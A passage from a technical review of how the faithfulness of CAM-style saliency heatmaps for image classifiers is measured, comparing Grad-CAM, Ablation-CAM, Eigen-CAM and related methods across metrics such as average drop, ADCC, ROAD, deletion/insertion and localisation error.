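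The deletion and insertion curves only partly show that Fake-CAM is uninformative. On VGG-16, its deletion area was 0.33, far worse than Grad-CAM's 0.11. But its insertion area of 0.36 beat Grad-CAM's 0.20, even though nearly all its pixels are tied and their order is arbitrary. Grad-CAM had the better insertion area on the other five networks.

As a remedy, Poppi and colleagues combine average drop with two other quantities. Complexity is the average value of the heatmap, and lower is better. Coherency is the correlation between the original heatmap and a new one that the same method makes from the masked picture, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined score, ADCC, is their harmonic mean:

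ADCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) )

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − average drop, so it is low whenever any of the three is low. Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had a coherency of 0.69, a complexity of 0.16 and an average drop of 0.66, which gives an ADCC of about 0.54. Fake-CAM has an excellent average drop, but its complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is almost 0. ADCC also narrows the gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50, to 75.3% against 75.9%, and Grad-CAM scores higher on two larger networks.

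ADCC can also mislead, because it can give a high score to a heatmap that ignores the image. Domeniconi and colleagues built HalfCAM, which has a value of 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Its complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is perfect because the heatmap never changes. Masking a photograph with HalfCAM halves the brightness of nearly every pixel, which often has little effect on a classifier. If the average drop is 10%, the ADCC is 0.73, well above Grad-CAM's score on VGG-16. In tests on four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

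The other two parts of ADCC, complexity and coherency, are also open to objection. If a classifier relies on the whole background, a faithful heatmap has to be large, and the complexity term penalizes large heatmaps. Nieradzik and colleagues add that it is easy to construct meaningless heatmaps with high coherency.

In *Opti-CAM*, Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) also try to fix what they call a "fundamental flaw" in two of the most common measures. Their method adjusts the channel weights for each picture to maximize the masked picture's class score. Average drop measures something close to this, so a low average drop is weak evidence that Opti-CAM's heatmaps are faithful.

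Domeniconi and colleagues tested the measures on pictures for which they knew what a correct heatmap should highlight. They placed coloured circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same backgrounds for every class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so they must have relied on the shapes. The researchers made heatmaps with ten methods and compared each measure's scores with how well the heatmaps matched the shapes. Average drop had the weakest correlation of all the measures, both on these pictures and on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures with removable parts.

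The best measure on the shapes was ARCC, the study's own variant of ADCC, which replaces average drop with a score called ROAD. Many of the shapes are small, which favors any measure that includes complexity. On FunnyBirds, ROAD by itself did about as well as ARCC.

### What should replace the hidden pixels?

Classifiers rarely see pictures with blacked-out areas during training, so a fall in confidence may be a reaction to the blacked-out area instead of the loss of evidence. The blacked-out area can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may take an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred picture, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

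Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified another problem, in tests that retrain the classifier on masked pictures. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, and the test paints over it. The new classifier can still answer correctly by looking at which side the paint is on, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another,

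I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here x′ is the masked picture, M the shape of the mask and C the class. The test measures the left side, but it should measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels. With a fixed fill colour, the mask can be identified from the picture, so the last term is zero and the information in the mask's shape, I(C; M), inflates the result.

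Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours, which makes the mask hard to detect. They found that with this fill they could skip the retraining without changing the results much, which saves up to 99% of the computation. The rankings of methods also depended less on whether the hottest or the coldest pixels were removed first.

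Domeniconi and colleagues turn ROAD into a single score. They remove 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the coldest and once with the hottest, and average the difference in confidence. If removing the coldest pixels leaves confidences of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and removing the hottest leaves 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.5. HalfCAM scores poorly because nearly all its pixels are tied, so they have no useful ranking.

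ROAD does not entirely remove the effect of the mask's shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred heatmaps or spread out their peaks without using the classifier. This processing cannot add information about what the classifier used, yet it improved the ROAD results in most comparisons. The problem is serious when comparing a smooth CAM with a method that scores every pixel separately. It matters less for Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM when all three use the same target layer, because their heatmaps are enlarged from the same coarse grid.

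The fill used for hidden patches still affects results. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. With black patches, the deletion areas ranged from 0.346 to 0.358 and a random ranking scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished heatmaps from a random ranking. When the network instead ignored the hidden patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. A standard convolutional network cannot leave out a patch as cleanly, because its filters pass over every pixel.

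Poolpol and colleagues also recommend comparing heatmaps that depend on the class separately from those that do not. When they averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over all classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion area worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. A gap between Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM on a deletion test may therefore come largely from Grad-CAM's access to the class.

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid making holes in the picture. They change every pixel very slightly, in the direction that most harms the classification, then restore the original pixels, starting with those the heatmap marks as hottest. The picture looks almost normal throughout, and if the heatmap is good, the classifier's confidence should recover quickly. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the picture, did best of the 16 methods they tested. But the test also uses gradients to choose the harmful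 changes, so it may favour gradient methods.

### Does scoring by removal favour ablation?

Ablation-CAM sets its weights by removing feature maps, while most of these measures remove pixels. If the method and the measure removed the same things in the same way, a good score would be guaranteed. Zhou and Shah (2022) prove this for text classifiers in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. Occlusion ranks each word by how much the classifier's output drops when that word alone is removed. It therefore gets a perfect score on a test that removes one word at a time and checks whether the ranking matches the drops. The slope version of Ablation-CAM satisfies Fu and colleagues' sensitivity axiom for the same reason.

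The link to pixel tests is much weaker. Ablation-CAM switches off one channel across the whole grid and records the class score. Pixel tests hide a patch of the picture, which changes many channels at once but mostly in one place, and they usually record the confidence instead of the score. In the earlier two-corner example, Ablation-CAM put equal heat on both corners although the head used only one. If each cell corresponds to one patch of the picture, hiding the patch at the unused corner changes nothing, so a deletion test can expose the mistake.

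A method that removes units one at a time may do poorly on a test that removes the same units cumulatively. Zhou and Shah removed words from film reviews, most important first, and measured the average fall in the model's confidence. Occlusion scored 0.509, slightly below the 0.525 of integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the input, scored 0.682. Occlusion misses words that can stand in for each other, such as "superb" and "beautiful" in the same review, just as Ablation-CAM misses redundant feature maps.

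So a good deletion score is evidence that Ablation-CAM's heatmaps are faithful, but the test is not entirely neutral, because both the method and the score define importance by the effect of removing something. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, so a deletion score is less relevant to someone who wants to know which small changes would alter the classifier's output.

The circularity is stronger for Score-CAM, which masks the image with each feature map in turn and sets that map's weight from the resulting confidence. Average drop uses nearly the same operation, and Score-CAM had the lowest average drop of the real methods on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested.

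### Optimising the measure itself

If an area under a curve measured faithfulness, it would make sense to search for the heatmap with the best area. Zhou and Shah did this for text by building up the ranking one word at a time and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They scored 0.740 on the film reviews, higher than any existing method. The optimised explanations also did well on average on other measures and were competitive in tests with known answers, although Zhou and Shah had worried that the measure would lose its value once they optimised for it (Goodhart's law).

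Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do the same for images by training a second network to produce the heatmaps. At each training step, they keep a randomly chosen number of the hottest pixels, run the classifier on the result and adjust the second network to bring the classifier's output closer to its output for the full image. Over many steps, this optimises the area under the insertion curve. The heatmaps also performed well on tests of stability and passed a test with randomised classifier weights.

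Møller and colleagues treat insertion and deletion as equivalent when both use the same fill, with one area equal to 1 minus the other. This holds for their version of deletion, which removes the coldest pixels first and records how much the output changes, but not for the usual version, which removes the hottest first. In the picture with two cats, the insertion area and the usual deletion area were both 0.75, so they added up to 1.5 instead of 1. Optimising insertion therefore does not guarantee a good result on the usual deletion test.

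A single ranking cannot always contain the best set of pixels of every size. Møller and colleagues show that the ranking with the best insertion area does so if each best set includes all the smaller ones, but a picture may not meet this condition. Suppose a dog's nose is the best single patch, giving a confidence of 0.4, but the two ears together give 0.9 and the nose and one ear give only 0.6. A ranking that starts with the nose cannot have both ears as its top two patches, so no heatmap can be best at both sizes.

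## Are ablation weights more faithful than gradient weights?

In older tests, Ablation-CAM's heatmaps were somewhat more faithful than Grad-CAM's on networks with fully connected layers, and about equally faithful on networks with global average pooling (GAP). A recent comparison shows no clear advantage for ablation on any of four networks. The older advantage may not come from removing feature maps, because XGrad-CAM does about as well with only one backward pass.

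### Keeping only the hottest pixels

Desai and Ramaswamy compared Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM on the ImageNet validation images. They showed each network only the hottest 20% of an image's pixels and measured the average drop in confidence, where a smaller drop is better.

| Network | Head | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | fully connected layers | 76.38% | 80.65% | 4.27 |
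| VGG-16 | fully connected layers | 41.52% | 45.15% | 3.63 |
| ResNet-50 | GAP | 31.01% | 31.70% | 0.69 |
| Inception-v3 | GAP | 23.91% | 24.24% | 0.33 |

If VGG-16 classifies a picture with 90% confidence, an average drop would leave its confidence at about 53% when it is given only the pixels Ablation-CAM highlights, and about 49% with those Grad-CAM highlights.

The win rates follow the same pattern. On AlexNet, Ablation-CAM had the smaller drop on 56.0% of the pictures and Grad-CAM on 34.6%. On ResNet-50 the split was much closer, 40.1% to 34.8%. On VGG-16, with the hottest 30% of pixels, it was 48.9% to 32.8%. The remaining pictures were ties. In many of these, both sets of pixels probably raised the confidence, which average drop counts as a drop of zero.

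Differences in the head explain this pattern well. The gap is clear on the networks with fully connected layers and small on those with GAP, where Desai and Ramaswamy expected nearly equal results. The earlier proof that the two kinds of weight coincide on GAP networks gives an independent reason to expect a smaller gap there. Without this proof, four networks would be weak evidence, because they also differ in depth and accuracy.

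Desai and Ramaswamy also varied the number of pixels and measured the drop in both the class score and the confidence. The drop in class score is arguably the fairer measure, because both methods explain that score. The next table shows by how many percentage points Grad-CAM's drop exceeded Ablation-CAM's.

| Network | Pixels kept | Gap in confidence drop | Gap in class score drop |
|---|---|---|---|
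| AlexNet | 20% | 4.27 | 7.59 |
| AlexNet | 50% | 3.80 | 7.71 |
| VGG-16 | 30% | 4.51 | 5.79 |
| VGG-16 | 50% | 5.83 | 6.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Ablation-CAM's lead is therefore larger when measured by the class score, and it doesn't depend on one particular choice of area. On VGG-16, the lead grows as more of the image becomes visible.

The AlexNet results are harder to trust. With Ablation-CAM, the network's confidence fell by 76.4% when it was given 20% of the pixels and by 76.6% when it was given half of them. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute the large drops to AlexNet's weaker ability to generalise. The network's confidence may also fall sharply on any image with large areas missing, in which case much of the drop would not depend on which pixels the heatmap selected.

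### How much comes from the formula?

On ResNet-50, the slope version of Ablation-CAM would produce the same heatmaps as Grad-CAM, so every picture would be a tie. Only about 25% were ties, because Desai and Ramaswamy used the published formula, which weights each map by the fractional drop in class score when that map is removed. On a network with global average pooling, this in effect multiplies each Grad-CAM weight by the map's mean activation. This extra factor probably explains the whole remaining gap between the two methods.

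So on ResNet-50, as long as the class score is positive, one backward pass and that multiplication give the same heatmap as running the head 2,048 times, once for each feature map.

The same factor may account for part of the gap on VGG-16 and AlexNet, because it gives less weight to weakly active maps. If those maps mostly respond to scattered background detail, the hottest 20% of pixels shift towards the object. This could lower the average drop even if the gradients were perfectly accurate.

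Comparing Ablation-CAM with plain Grad-CAM cannot separate this effect from the benefit of removing maps. A better control for VGG-16 would be Grad-CAM with each weight multiplied by the map's mean activation. If this control were as faithful as Ablation-CAM, the hundreds of extra runs of the head would not have improved faithfulness.

### Hiding the hottest pixels

Fu and colleagues avoided the extra factor by testing the slope version. They used VGG-16 and ImageNet validation images, but hid the hottest 20% of pixels instead of keeping them, so a larger drop in confidence indicates a more faithful heatmap.

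| Weights | Share of confidence lost |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.469 |
| Ablation-CAM, slope | 0.484 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.491 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.494 |

Ablation-CAM beats Grad-CAM by only 0.015, and XGrad-CAM does slightly better than Ablation-CAM. Chance is unlikely to explain even gaps this small, because ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images. On this evidence, Grad-CAM does worse on VGG-16 because it takes a plain average of the gradients, and XGrad-CAM's activation-weighted average recovers everything that ablation gains.

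In Li and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests on VGG-16, described earlier, XGrad-CAM scored between Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM, somewhat closer to Ablation-CAM. Ablation-CAM may therefore score slightly better than XGrad-CAM on some measures, but XGrad-CAM achieves most of the same improvement over Grad-CAM without removing any feature maps.

The masking test has a weakness that matters for such small gaps. Fu and colleagues did not hide all the selected pixels completely. They blended each one with a fixed average colour μ, according to its heat M:

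masked pixel = (1 − M) × original + M × μ

A pixel with a heat of 1 disappears, while one with a heat of 0.6 keeps 40% of its original value. As with average drop, this favors a heatmap that stays bright over a larger area, even if it ranks the pixels in the same order as a more concentrated heatmap.

This may be why Grad-CAM++ came first. When Fu and colleagues asked people which class a heatmap showed, Grad-CAM++ scored about 0.31, while the other methods scored 0.70 or more. They point out that the masking test can't detect this fault because ImageNet pictures usually contain a single class of object. Since a method with such a serious fault can come first in the test, Ablation-CAM's lead of 0.015 is only modest evidence of faithfulness.

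### What people made of the heatmaps

Desai and Ramaswamy also asked people to choose between heatmaps from the two methods. Of 250 points, Ablation-CAM received 130.8 and Grad-CAM 62.8, with the other 56.4 going to neither. Ablation-CAM won much more clearly here than in any of the tests on the network itself.

But people can't see what the network computed, and they are likely to prefer a heatmap that covers the whole object and little else. Desai and Ramaswamy use example pictures as evidence for Ablation-CAM because its heatmaps cover more of an object, or more objects of the same kind. If the classifier recognised an alligator by its snout alone, a heatmap of the whole animal would look better but be less faithful than one of only the snout.

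Asking people to identify the class is a stricter test because it has a right answer. The viewer sees a heatmap made for one of two classes in a picture and has to say which class it is for. In Desai and Ramaswamy's study, viewers were right 73.6% of the time with Ablation-CAM and 65.4% with Grad-CAM.

Fu and colleagues did not find this advantage. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC, chose 100 pictures that each contained exactly two classes, and showed the heatmaps to five people. Viewers could also answer "none" or "both", which always counted as wrong. They answered correctly about 70.0% of the time with Ablation-CAM and 70.9% with Grad-CAM. If all five people judged both classes in every picture, the difference is about nine answers out of 1,000 for each method.

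The disagreement may come from the formula, since Fu and colleagues used the slope and the original study used the fraction. It may also come from how Fu and colleagues displayed the heatmaps. They multiplied each one by the output of Guided Backprop, a method that uses modified gradients to pick out fine detail such as edges and fur. They argue that this makes the object easier to recognise without changing how well the heatmap separates classes, but it could also hide a difference between two methods. A faint patch of heat on the wrong object may be easy to ignore in an ordinary heatmap and more noticeable once it reveals a recognisable face.

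Even a correct answer doesn't prove that a heatmap is faithful. Suppose a classifier recognises horses partly by their riders. A faithful heatmap for "horse" would include the person, and some viewers would answer "person" or "both". A less faithful heatmap that covered only the horse would score better.

### A network that cannot see part of the picture

The VGG-16 variant from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, described earlier, does not use a strip at the bottom of the picture, so any heat there is a mistake that can be identified without human judgement.

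The researchers used two sets of 100 pictures, with one picture for each of 100 animal classes. For the first set, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to a strip from the bottom of another photograph of the same class. The second set is the generated pictures of stacked animals mentioned earlier. Their measure compares the heat in the unseen strip with the heat in the whole picture:

μ = 100 × ‖heat in the strip‖ / ‖heat in the picture‖

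Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values, and lower is better.

| Weights | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because the formula squares the heat, a score of 21 means only about 4% of the squared heat lies in the strip. The mistake is still real, and Ablation-CAM makes it almost as often as Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM's average scores are lower by 1.7 and 0.8 points, but scores for individual pictures vary by about 10 points around the averages, so with 100 pictures these differences could be due to chance.

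Every method in the table except HiResCAM fails because, as explained earlier, it applies one weight to a whole feature map. Ablation-CAM correctly measures a map's effect on the class score by removing the map, but then applies the resulting weight to the entire map, including the rows that the head cannot use.

Ablation has an advantage when a map is active only in cells the head does not use. Suppose a map has two cells, 0 at the top and 4 at the bottom, and the head uses only the top cell, multiplying it by 1. The gradients are 1 and 0, so Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of 0.5 and puts a heat of 2 in the bottom cell. Removing the map does not change the score, so Ablation-CAM gives it a weight of 0 and no heat.

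Ablation has little chance to benefit from this in the test pictures, because both animals are of the same class and a filter that responds to the upper one will usually respond to the lower one too. That filter's map then affects the score, gets a positive weight and adds the lower animal to the heatmap. Ablation might do better than Grad-CAM with a different kind of object in the unseen strip, but we can't tell from these results.

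Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for Grad-CAM on a smaller network with random, untrained weights. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a pooling layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the pooled maps. For more than 20 filters, the expected heat at any location is at least

C × (V − 20)/√V × ‖m‖

where m is the patch of the picture at that location and C is a positive constant that depends on the sizes of the layers and the scale of the random weights. The formula is the same for both halves of the picture. Wherever the patch is not completely black, Grad-CAM is expected to produce some heat, whether or not the network can use that location.

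The proof's random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected heat before the final ReLU is zero. It becomes positive only because the ReLU discards the negative values. The proof confirms that using a single weight per map doesn't prevent misplaced heat, but it doesn't establish how much a trained network will produce. The experiment on the trained network is therefore stronger evidence.

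HiResCAM gets a perfect score of zero, but its heatmaps are blank over the lower 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture is hidden from the network. The cells just above the hidden strip lie in blocked rows, but the pixels there still influence the class score through cells higher up. A perfect score on this test therefore shows that a heatmap doesn't highlight hidden pixels, but the heatmap may still omit pixels that influence the class score.

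### Newer networks

The networks in Desai and Ramaswamy's tests date from 2012 to 2015, and few recent papers score both methods on the same newer classifier. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) did so for four networks, including ConvNeXt-Large, a convolutional network from 2022. For each network, they sampled 1,000 validation pictures and kept those it classified correctly. They removed the hottest 5% of pixels and measured the fall in confidence in percentage points, so a larger fall is better.

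| Network | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 17.0 | 19.2 | −2.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 13.6 | −0.2 |
| VGG-19 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 0.3 |

Williamson and colleagues tested each method only against their own, CASE, but their p-values give a rough idea of the uncertainty. They correspond to a standard error of about 0.6 points per comparison on DenseNet, ResNet and VGG, and about 1.3 points on ConvNeXt. If the standard errors are similar for Ablation-CAM against Grad-CAM, none of the four differences between those two methods reaches two standard errors.

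In theory, ablation and gradient weights should tie on ResNet-50, but ablation should have an advantage on VGG-19 because of its fully connected layers. Ablation's lead of 0.3 points on VGG-19 is compatible with no advantage. It is also compatible with a lead of about 1 point, which would be 8% of the total drop and similar in proportion to the gap on VGG-16 in the original study. This test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the older result.

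On ConvNeXt, Grad-CAM leads by about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at most. The lead may also have a technical cause. ConvNeXt's feature maps contain negative values, which trigger the problem with replacement values in the pytorch-grad-cam library described earlier. If the researchers used that code, the ablation weights for ConvNeXt would be a poor measure of how much each map contributed.

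Williamson and colleagues also examined whether the heatmaps depend on the class. For each picture, they made one heatmap for the network's top class and another for its second choice, then counted how many of the hottest 5% of pixels the two had in common. They used a statistical test to check whether the typical overlap was below 50%. Both Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet, but neither passed on ConvNeXt, ResNet or VGG.

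Heatmaps for two classes can overlap heavily and still be faithful. Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, and a network's top two guesses are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, so a faithful heatmap for either breed may well highlight the same dog. Even so, the large overlap means that switching from gradients to ablation does not fix heatmaps that barely change with the class.

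The success on DenseNet is also less impressive than it looks. Williamson and colleagues attribute the success to a compact set of selective features, because fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. But the layer they chose has only 32 channels. DenseNet joins these to the outputs of earlier layers and passes 1,920 channels to the head, so heatmaps from that layer leave out most of what the head uses. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before pooling, which contains all 1,920, both Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM failed the test.

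CASE reduces the overlap by changing the gradient itself. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class, averages their gradients and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction:

g′ = g − (g · ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) × ḡ

Here g is the target class's gradient and ḡ is the average gradient of the confused classes. If g = (2, 1) and ḡ = (1, 1), the shared part is (1.5, 1.5), and removing it leaves (0.5, −0.5). The first feature now has a positive weight and the second a negative one, although both raised the target's score. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. Unlike Grad-CAM, it highlights what separates the target class from the classes most easily confused with it.

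No method caused the largest fall in confidence on all four networks. Score-CAM led on ConvNeXt, CASE on ResNet and LayerCAM on VGG, while Score-CAM and LayerCAM tied on DenseNet. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also reports no consistent ranking across networks and settings. Score-CAM did better than most, but the circularity described earlier may have helped it.

### When the same method gets different scores

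Differences between implementations can be larger than the differences between ablation and gradient weights. Comparing XGrad-CAM with Grad-CAM can reveal this, because on ResNet-50 the two should produce identical heatmaps when the target layer feeds GAP directly. Two recent papers report results for both methods on ImageNet images. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, and *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) adapts the weights to each image. Neither paper includes Ablation-CAM in its main comparison.

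| Average drop on ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Dekdegue and colleagues | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| Sahar and colleagues | 54.1% | 64.9% |

XGrad-CAM is better by 3.8 points in one paper and worse by 10.8 in the other. The 10.8-point gap is about five standard errors, so chance can't explain it. By comparison, Desai and Ramaswamy found a gap of 3.6 points between Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

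One possible cause is that Sahar and colleagues used the final convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, that layer's output passes through normalisation, an addition and a ReLU before pooling. Its values can be negative and its gradients differ from cell to cell, so the proof that the methods agree does not apply.

Negative values are a particular problem for XGrad-CAM because it divides by the sum of the map's cells, which negative values can bring close to zero. For example, if a map has cells of 3 and −2 with gradients of 1 and 0, the weight is 3/1 = 3. If the second cell is −2.9 instead, the sum falls to 0.1 and the weight jumps to 30, although the map's contribution to the score has not changed. The slope version of Ablation-CAM would be just as unstable because it divides by the same sum. The published fraction avoids this division, which is a practical argument for using it on layers with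 negative values.

Dekdegue and colleagues also tested VGG-16, where XGrad-CAM's weights closely approximate the slope version of ablation. XGrad-CAM had a larger average drop than Grad-CAM on ImageNet (18.2% against 16.9%) but a smaller one on PASCAL VOC (27.0% against 30.9%). They multiplied each picture by its whole heatmap, without keeping the number of pixels equal, so the size of the highlighted area may have influenced both results. Still, the ImageNet ranking is the reverse of what Fu and colleagues found on the same network and dataset.

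None of these recent comparisons uses medical images, where the evidence for a diagnosis may be a small spot in a large scan. Results on photographs of animals and everyday objects are a poor guide to which weights would work better on medical scans.

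## Does an Eigen-CAM heatmap reflect the classifier's decision?

An Eigen-CAM heatmap shows where the target layer responds most strongly. If a picture contains one large object, the evidence for the class is usually in the same place, and Eigen-CAM can then score about as well as Grad-CAM. But the calculation leaves out the classifier's head, so the heatmap stays the same however the head uses the features. The heatmap is therefore better evidence about the feature extractor than about the decision.

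### The localisation results

The main argument for Eigen-CAM is a localisation test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin kept the part of each heatmap above a threshold, drew a box around the largest connected piece and compared that box with one a person had drawn. The table gives the error rates in per cent. The figures for the other methods match those in *CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017), which introduced a method that traces strong activations from the class output back to the pixels.

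| Network | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM | Original CAM | CNN Fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.02 | 71.16 | 67.19 | 65.70 |
| VGG-16 | 47.67 | 56.51 | 57.20 | 55.22 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.28 | 74.26 | 60.09 | 57.53 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.07 | 75.29 | 55.37 | 56.72 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.26 | 64.84 | 48.34 | 54.31 |

Eigen-CAM has the lowest error on four of the five networks. The exception is ResNet-101, where the original CAM's error is almost 7 points lower and that of CNN Fixations is slightly lower. On DenseNet-121, Eigen-CAM's error is only 0.3 points lower than the original CAM's, although the paper's text gives the improvement as 2.7%.

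These results are less impressive than they look because the scoring favoured Eigen-CAM. Mopuri and colleagues counted a hit only if the network's top guess was correct and the box had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the labelled one. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Every misclassified image therefore counted as an error, however good the box. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin scored Eigen-CAM on the boxes alone, for the whole validation set, because the method doesn't depend on the class.

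A fuller version of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju (2016), reports that VGG-16 misclassified 30.38% of the images. Wrong labels therefore accounted for more than half of Grad-CAM's 56.51% error. On the images that the network classified correctly, Grad-CAM's error was (56.51 − 30.38) / (100 − 30.38), or 37.5%.

Eigen-CAM's 47.67% covers all the images, so it isn't directly comparable with 37.5% either. If the label were ignored, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 would need good boxes for (56.51 − 47.67) / 30.38, or 29%, of the misclassified images to match Eigen-CAM.

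| Network | Images misclassified | Grad-CAM's good boxes on correctly classified images | Good boxes needed on misclassified images to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 30.4% | 62.5% | 29% |
| AlexNet | 44.2% | 56.8% | 35% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 58.6% | 43% |

Misclassified images are probably harder, since many contain small or multiple objects, and a heatmap for the wrong class may highlight the wrong object. Even so, Grad-CAM could do much worse on them than on the other images and still tie with Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM's published lead therefore doesn't establish that it produces better boxes.

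### Grad-CAM's figures on GAP networks

The last three networks in the first table end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Grad-CAM and the original CAM give identical heatmaps for such networks when the target layer feeds the pooling directly, yet their errors in the table differ by 14 to 20 points. For GoogLeNet, Selvaraju reports an error of 60.09% for both methods, not the 74.26% in the table.

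Mopuri and colleagues used the threshold from each method's own paper, so the boxes could differ even if the heatmaps did not. The 20-point difference on DenseNet-121 seems too large for the thresholds alone to explain. Mopuri and colleagues may also have taken Grad-CAM's feature maps from an earlier layer, with normalisation or a ReLU still between the maps and the pooling step. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin write that they took all results except Grad-CAM's from this earlier paper, but their five Grad-CAM results also match the ones in it.

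The original CAM's figures are a better guide than Grad-CAM's to what gradient weights can do on these networks. Eigen-CAM matches the original CAM on DenseNet-121 and does clearly worse on ResNet-101, even though only the original CAM was penalized for wrong labels. The original CAM required altering and retraining AlexNet and VGG-16, so Mopuri and colleagues marked its figures for those two networks as not comparable. The Eigen-CAM paper reprints them without the mark.

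### Thresholds and single objects

The threshold for drawing Eigen-CAM's boxes ranged from 5% to 15% of the maximum, depending on the network. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin don't explain how they chose the threshold for each network. If they picked the value that gave the best result on the validation images, the reported error rates understate the true error.

The choice of threshold can decide whether a box counts as correct. Suppose an object covers a row of five cells with heat values of 0.08, 0.1, 1, 0.6 and 0.12. A threshold of 5% keeps all five cells and gives a perfect box. A threshold of 15% keeps only two, which lowers the IoU to 0.4, and the box no longer counts. The number of crops also affects the result. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues measured an error of 59.65% with one crop of each image and 56.51% with ten.

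More basically, this test hardly requires a heatmap to depend on the class. Most ImageNet pictures contain only one labelled class of object, so a method that finds the most prominent object will often succeed without any information about the decision. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM's gradients with their absolute values, which removes the difference between evidence for and against a class, yet the localisation error fell from 59.65% to 58.19%. They warned that the test doesn't fully capture how well a method separates classes.

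### A comparison on newer networks

*SVD-Fusion CAM* tested Eigen-CAM on faithfulness as well as localisation. It used two networks from the EfficientNet family and two sets of images:

- EfficientNet-B0 classified photographs from PASCAL VOC, in which the objects covered 44.4% of the picture on average. The localisation tests used 1,401 photographs and a final grid of 7 by 7 cells.
- EfficientNet-B1 sorted brain scans from a dataset called BRISC into three types of tumour and "no tumour", with 97.9% accuracy. The localisation tests used 859 scans with tumours, which covered 3.3% of the image on average, and a final grid of 8 by 8 cells.

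The deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the hottest pixels first, used 180 images from each set. All the methods in the table below used the deepest convolutional layer. As before, an even heatmap has a lift of 1.

| Measure | Eigen-CAM, VOC | Grad-CAM, VOC | Eigen-CAM, scans | Grad-CAM, scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.5725 | 0.3613 | 0.5559 | 0.4652 |
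| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.6398 | 0.8369 | 0.7061 | 0.8225 |
| Hottest point inside target | 55.54% | 89.01% | 12.22% | 19.91% |
| Median lift | 1.02 | 1.53 | 0.56 | 1.65 |
| Mean IoU | 17.12% | 37.75% | 6.24% | 11.77% |

Eigen-CAM is worse on every measure. On the photographs, a random point would land inside the target about 44% of the time, so 55.54% is only a little better than chance.

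Eigen-CAM's faithfulness scores on the photographs are also close to those of an uninformative heatmap. If a heatmap ranked the pixels at random, the deletion and insertion tests would give the network the same kinds of partly masked pictures, so the areas under the two curves would be equal on average, provided both tests used the same fill. On the photographs, the difference between the areas is 0.07 for Eigen-CAM and 0.48 for Grad-CAM. On the scans, the differences are 0.15 and 0.36.

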